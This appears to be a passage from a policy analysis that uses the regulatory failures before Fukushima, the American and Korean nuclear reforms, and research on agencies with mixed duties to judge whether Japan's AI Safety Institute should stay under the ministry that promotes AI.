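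On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed its own investigation commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which held more than 900 hours of hearings, interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described the regulators' independence from politics, the operators and the ministries promoting nuclear energy as "a mockery".

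The commission gave specific examples:

- By 2006 NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could black out the plant. TEPCO put off the improvements, and NISA didn't force it to act.
- NISA knew of measures that American regulators had ordered after the attacks of September 2001, to keep reactors cool after heavy damage, but didn't pass them on to the operators. The commission thought that TEPCO might have prevented the accident if it had adopted them.
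- In 1993 the Nuclear Safety Commission told operators that they needn't consider a long loss of power. It then asked the companies to write the justification for its own decision.

Few of these examples involve METI ordering its safety agency to overlook problems. The regulators knew less than the companies they supervised, they worked for a government that wanted reactors to run, and a new requirement might have raised doubts about plants they had already approved. Staff in that position can go easy on an industry without being told to.

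NISA also helped with promotion directly. In July 2011 the utility Chubu Electric disclosed that NISA had asked it to bring local people to a 2007 public symposium to ask favourable questions about using plutonium fuel at its Hamaoka plant.

Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority on 19 September 2012. The authority belongs administratively to the environment ministry, but it makes its own decisions through five commissioners, whom the Prime Minister appoints with parliament's consent. Its staff may not go back to ministries that promote nuclear power, although the law allowed exceptions in the first five years. The authority issued stricter standards in 2013. In November 2024 it rejected Tsuruga No. 2, the first reactor to fail the new standards, because an active fault might run beneath it.

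NISA had never made a comparable decision, but when Japan moved nuclear regulation out of METI, it also rewrote the law and the safety standards, and the Fukushima disaster had turned much of the public against nuclear power. Most of the new authority's first staff came from NISA. In 2022 some of its officials met METI's energy agency privately about letting reactors run for more than 60 years, before the commissioners had discussed the subject in public. After a campaign group revealed the meetings, the authority agreed to keep records of such contacts.

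The Nuclear Safety Commission's record weakens the case for having the Cabinet Office supervise J-AISI jointly with METI. The commission was a Cabinet Office body that oversaw NISA, METI's safety agency, and it gave way to the industry as NISA did. But the proposal would give the Cabinet Office a say over J-AISI's goals and funding, whereas the commission could only review and advise.

### The American and Korean reforms

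The United States separated the promotion of civilian nuclear power from its safety regulation without waiting for a disaster. A 1954 law had made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both. In the early 1970s, public hearings on emergency cooling revealed that the commission had played down doubts held by some of its own experts. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in January 1975. Another agency, later absorbed by the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

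Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator's practices. Many of the regulator's staff had come from its predecessor. Politicians can still put pressure on the regulator. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to weigh the benefits of nuclear power as well as its risks. Making a regulator separate protects it more from a promotional ministry than from a president who shares the ministry's aims.

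In South Korea, a predecessor of MSIT, the Ministry of Education, Science and Technology, both regulated nuclear safety and funded nuclear research until 2011. In October 2011, seven months after Fukushima, the government created a separate Nuclear Safety and Security Commission under the President. In early 2013, President-elect Park Geun-hye's transition team planned to put the commission under her new science and ICT ministry, MSIT's direct predecessor. Opposition politicians and nuclear experts objected, and the commission went to the Prime Minister's office instead. In May 2013 the commission had two reactors shut down after discovering that suppliers had forged the test certificates for safety-related cables, which embarrassed the state-owned nuclear company.

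South Koreans have already argued over whether this ministry should house a safety body for a technology it develops, and they decided against it for nuclear reactors. Eleven years later, the government put AI safety under MSIT with little public debate.

### What research says about mixed duties

In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard explanation of why combined duties can go wrong. If a boss rewards results that are easy to measure, workers with several tasks neglect work that is hard to measure, even when they care about both. Safety suffers because its success, an accident that doesn't happen, is hard to measure. The legal scholar Eric Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) similarly argues that government agencies with several goals tend to neglect those that are secondary and hard to measure. J-AISI's grant targets, which count guides, tools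 and data sets, raise the same problem inside a safety body.

Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist at George Washington University, tested the idea in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). He found that American regulators with other duties tended to perform worse than agencies that only regulated. But he doubts that splitting them up would reliably fix the problem. Governments often combine duties because the work has to be coordinated, and after a split officials still have to coordinate it, now across separate agencies.

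Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, which collected revenue from offshore oil and also oversaw drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, critics blamed the combination of roles, and the government split the agency into three. Carrigan found that the service had already kept the two jobs largely separate, in different divisions. He attributes its light oversight more to politics, because Congress and much of the public wanted more domestic oil at the time. If he is right, a separate safety agency would have faced the same political pressure.

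Mixed agencies can also improve without being split up. In *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman studied the federal energy commission that licenses American dams. In 1986 Congress gave wildlife agencies more say in the commission's decisions, and the commission then took more account of fish and wildlife. This supports giving a body with different aims a formal say in J-AISI's affairs. The Cabinet Office may be the wrong choice, because it wrote J-AISI's current promotional purpose. A police, health or defence ministry would be more like the wildlife agencies. All three already have seats on J-AISI's council, though their votes there don't control its money.

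Carrigan's account fits the AI institutes better than a simple conflict-of-interest explanation does. In Britain and the United States, changes in political leaders' priorities altered the institutes more than their host departments did. Japan's nuclear history is still a reason for caution, because METI's safety agency performed badly for years before anything happened that outsiders could see.

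### Where the comparison with reactors fails

NISA could hold up a power station, and each month of delay cost its owner a great deal of money, but the AI institutes neither license nor inspect. A nuclear regulator influenced by industry lets a dangerous plant run, while an AI institute in the same position would more likely leave an awkward question out of its tests or withhold the answer. Outsiders would find this harder to notice because there would be no licence they could later cite as evidence.

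METI had reason to protect the Japanese utilities that ran every commercial reactor in the country. With AI, however, that motive applies mainly to the Japanese developers it funds through GENIAC, because the most capable models used in Japan come from American companies.

Reactor engineers also had decades of agreed standards to enforce, and the parliamentary commission could show which precautions NISA had failed to require. AI evaluators don't yet agree on what a sufficient test is. A separate institute wouldn't be much use if its tests were weak, so skilled staff and access to models are more urgent than they were for nuclear regulators.

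Copying the nuclear reform could shrink J-AISI. The rule that keeps nuclear regulators from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power works for an authority with hundreds of permanent posts. But J-AISI relies partly on officials on loan, and few would come from METI if they couldn't go back. A narrower rule might suit it better, such as barring anyone on loan from METI from evaluating models that METI helped fund.

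J-AISI would become more like NISA if its test results determined who received a certificate or an order while IPA remained its host. METI would then supervise a body whose findings could stop a Japanese company's product, as it did with NISA before 2011.
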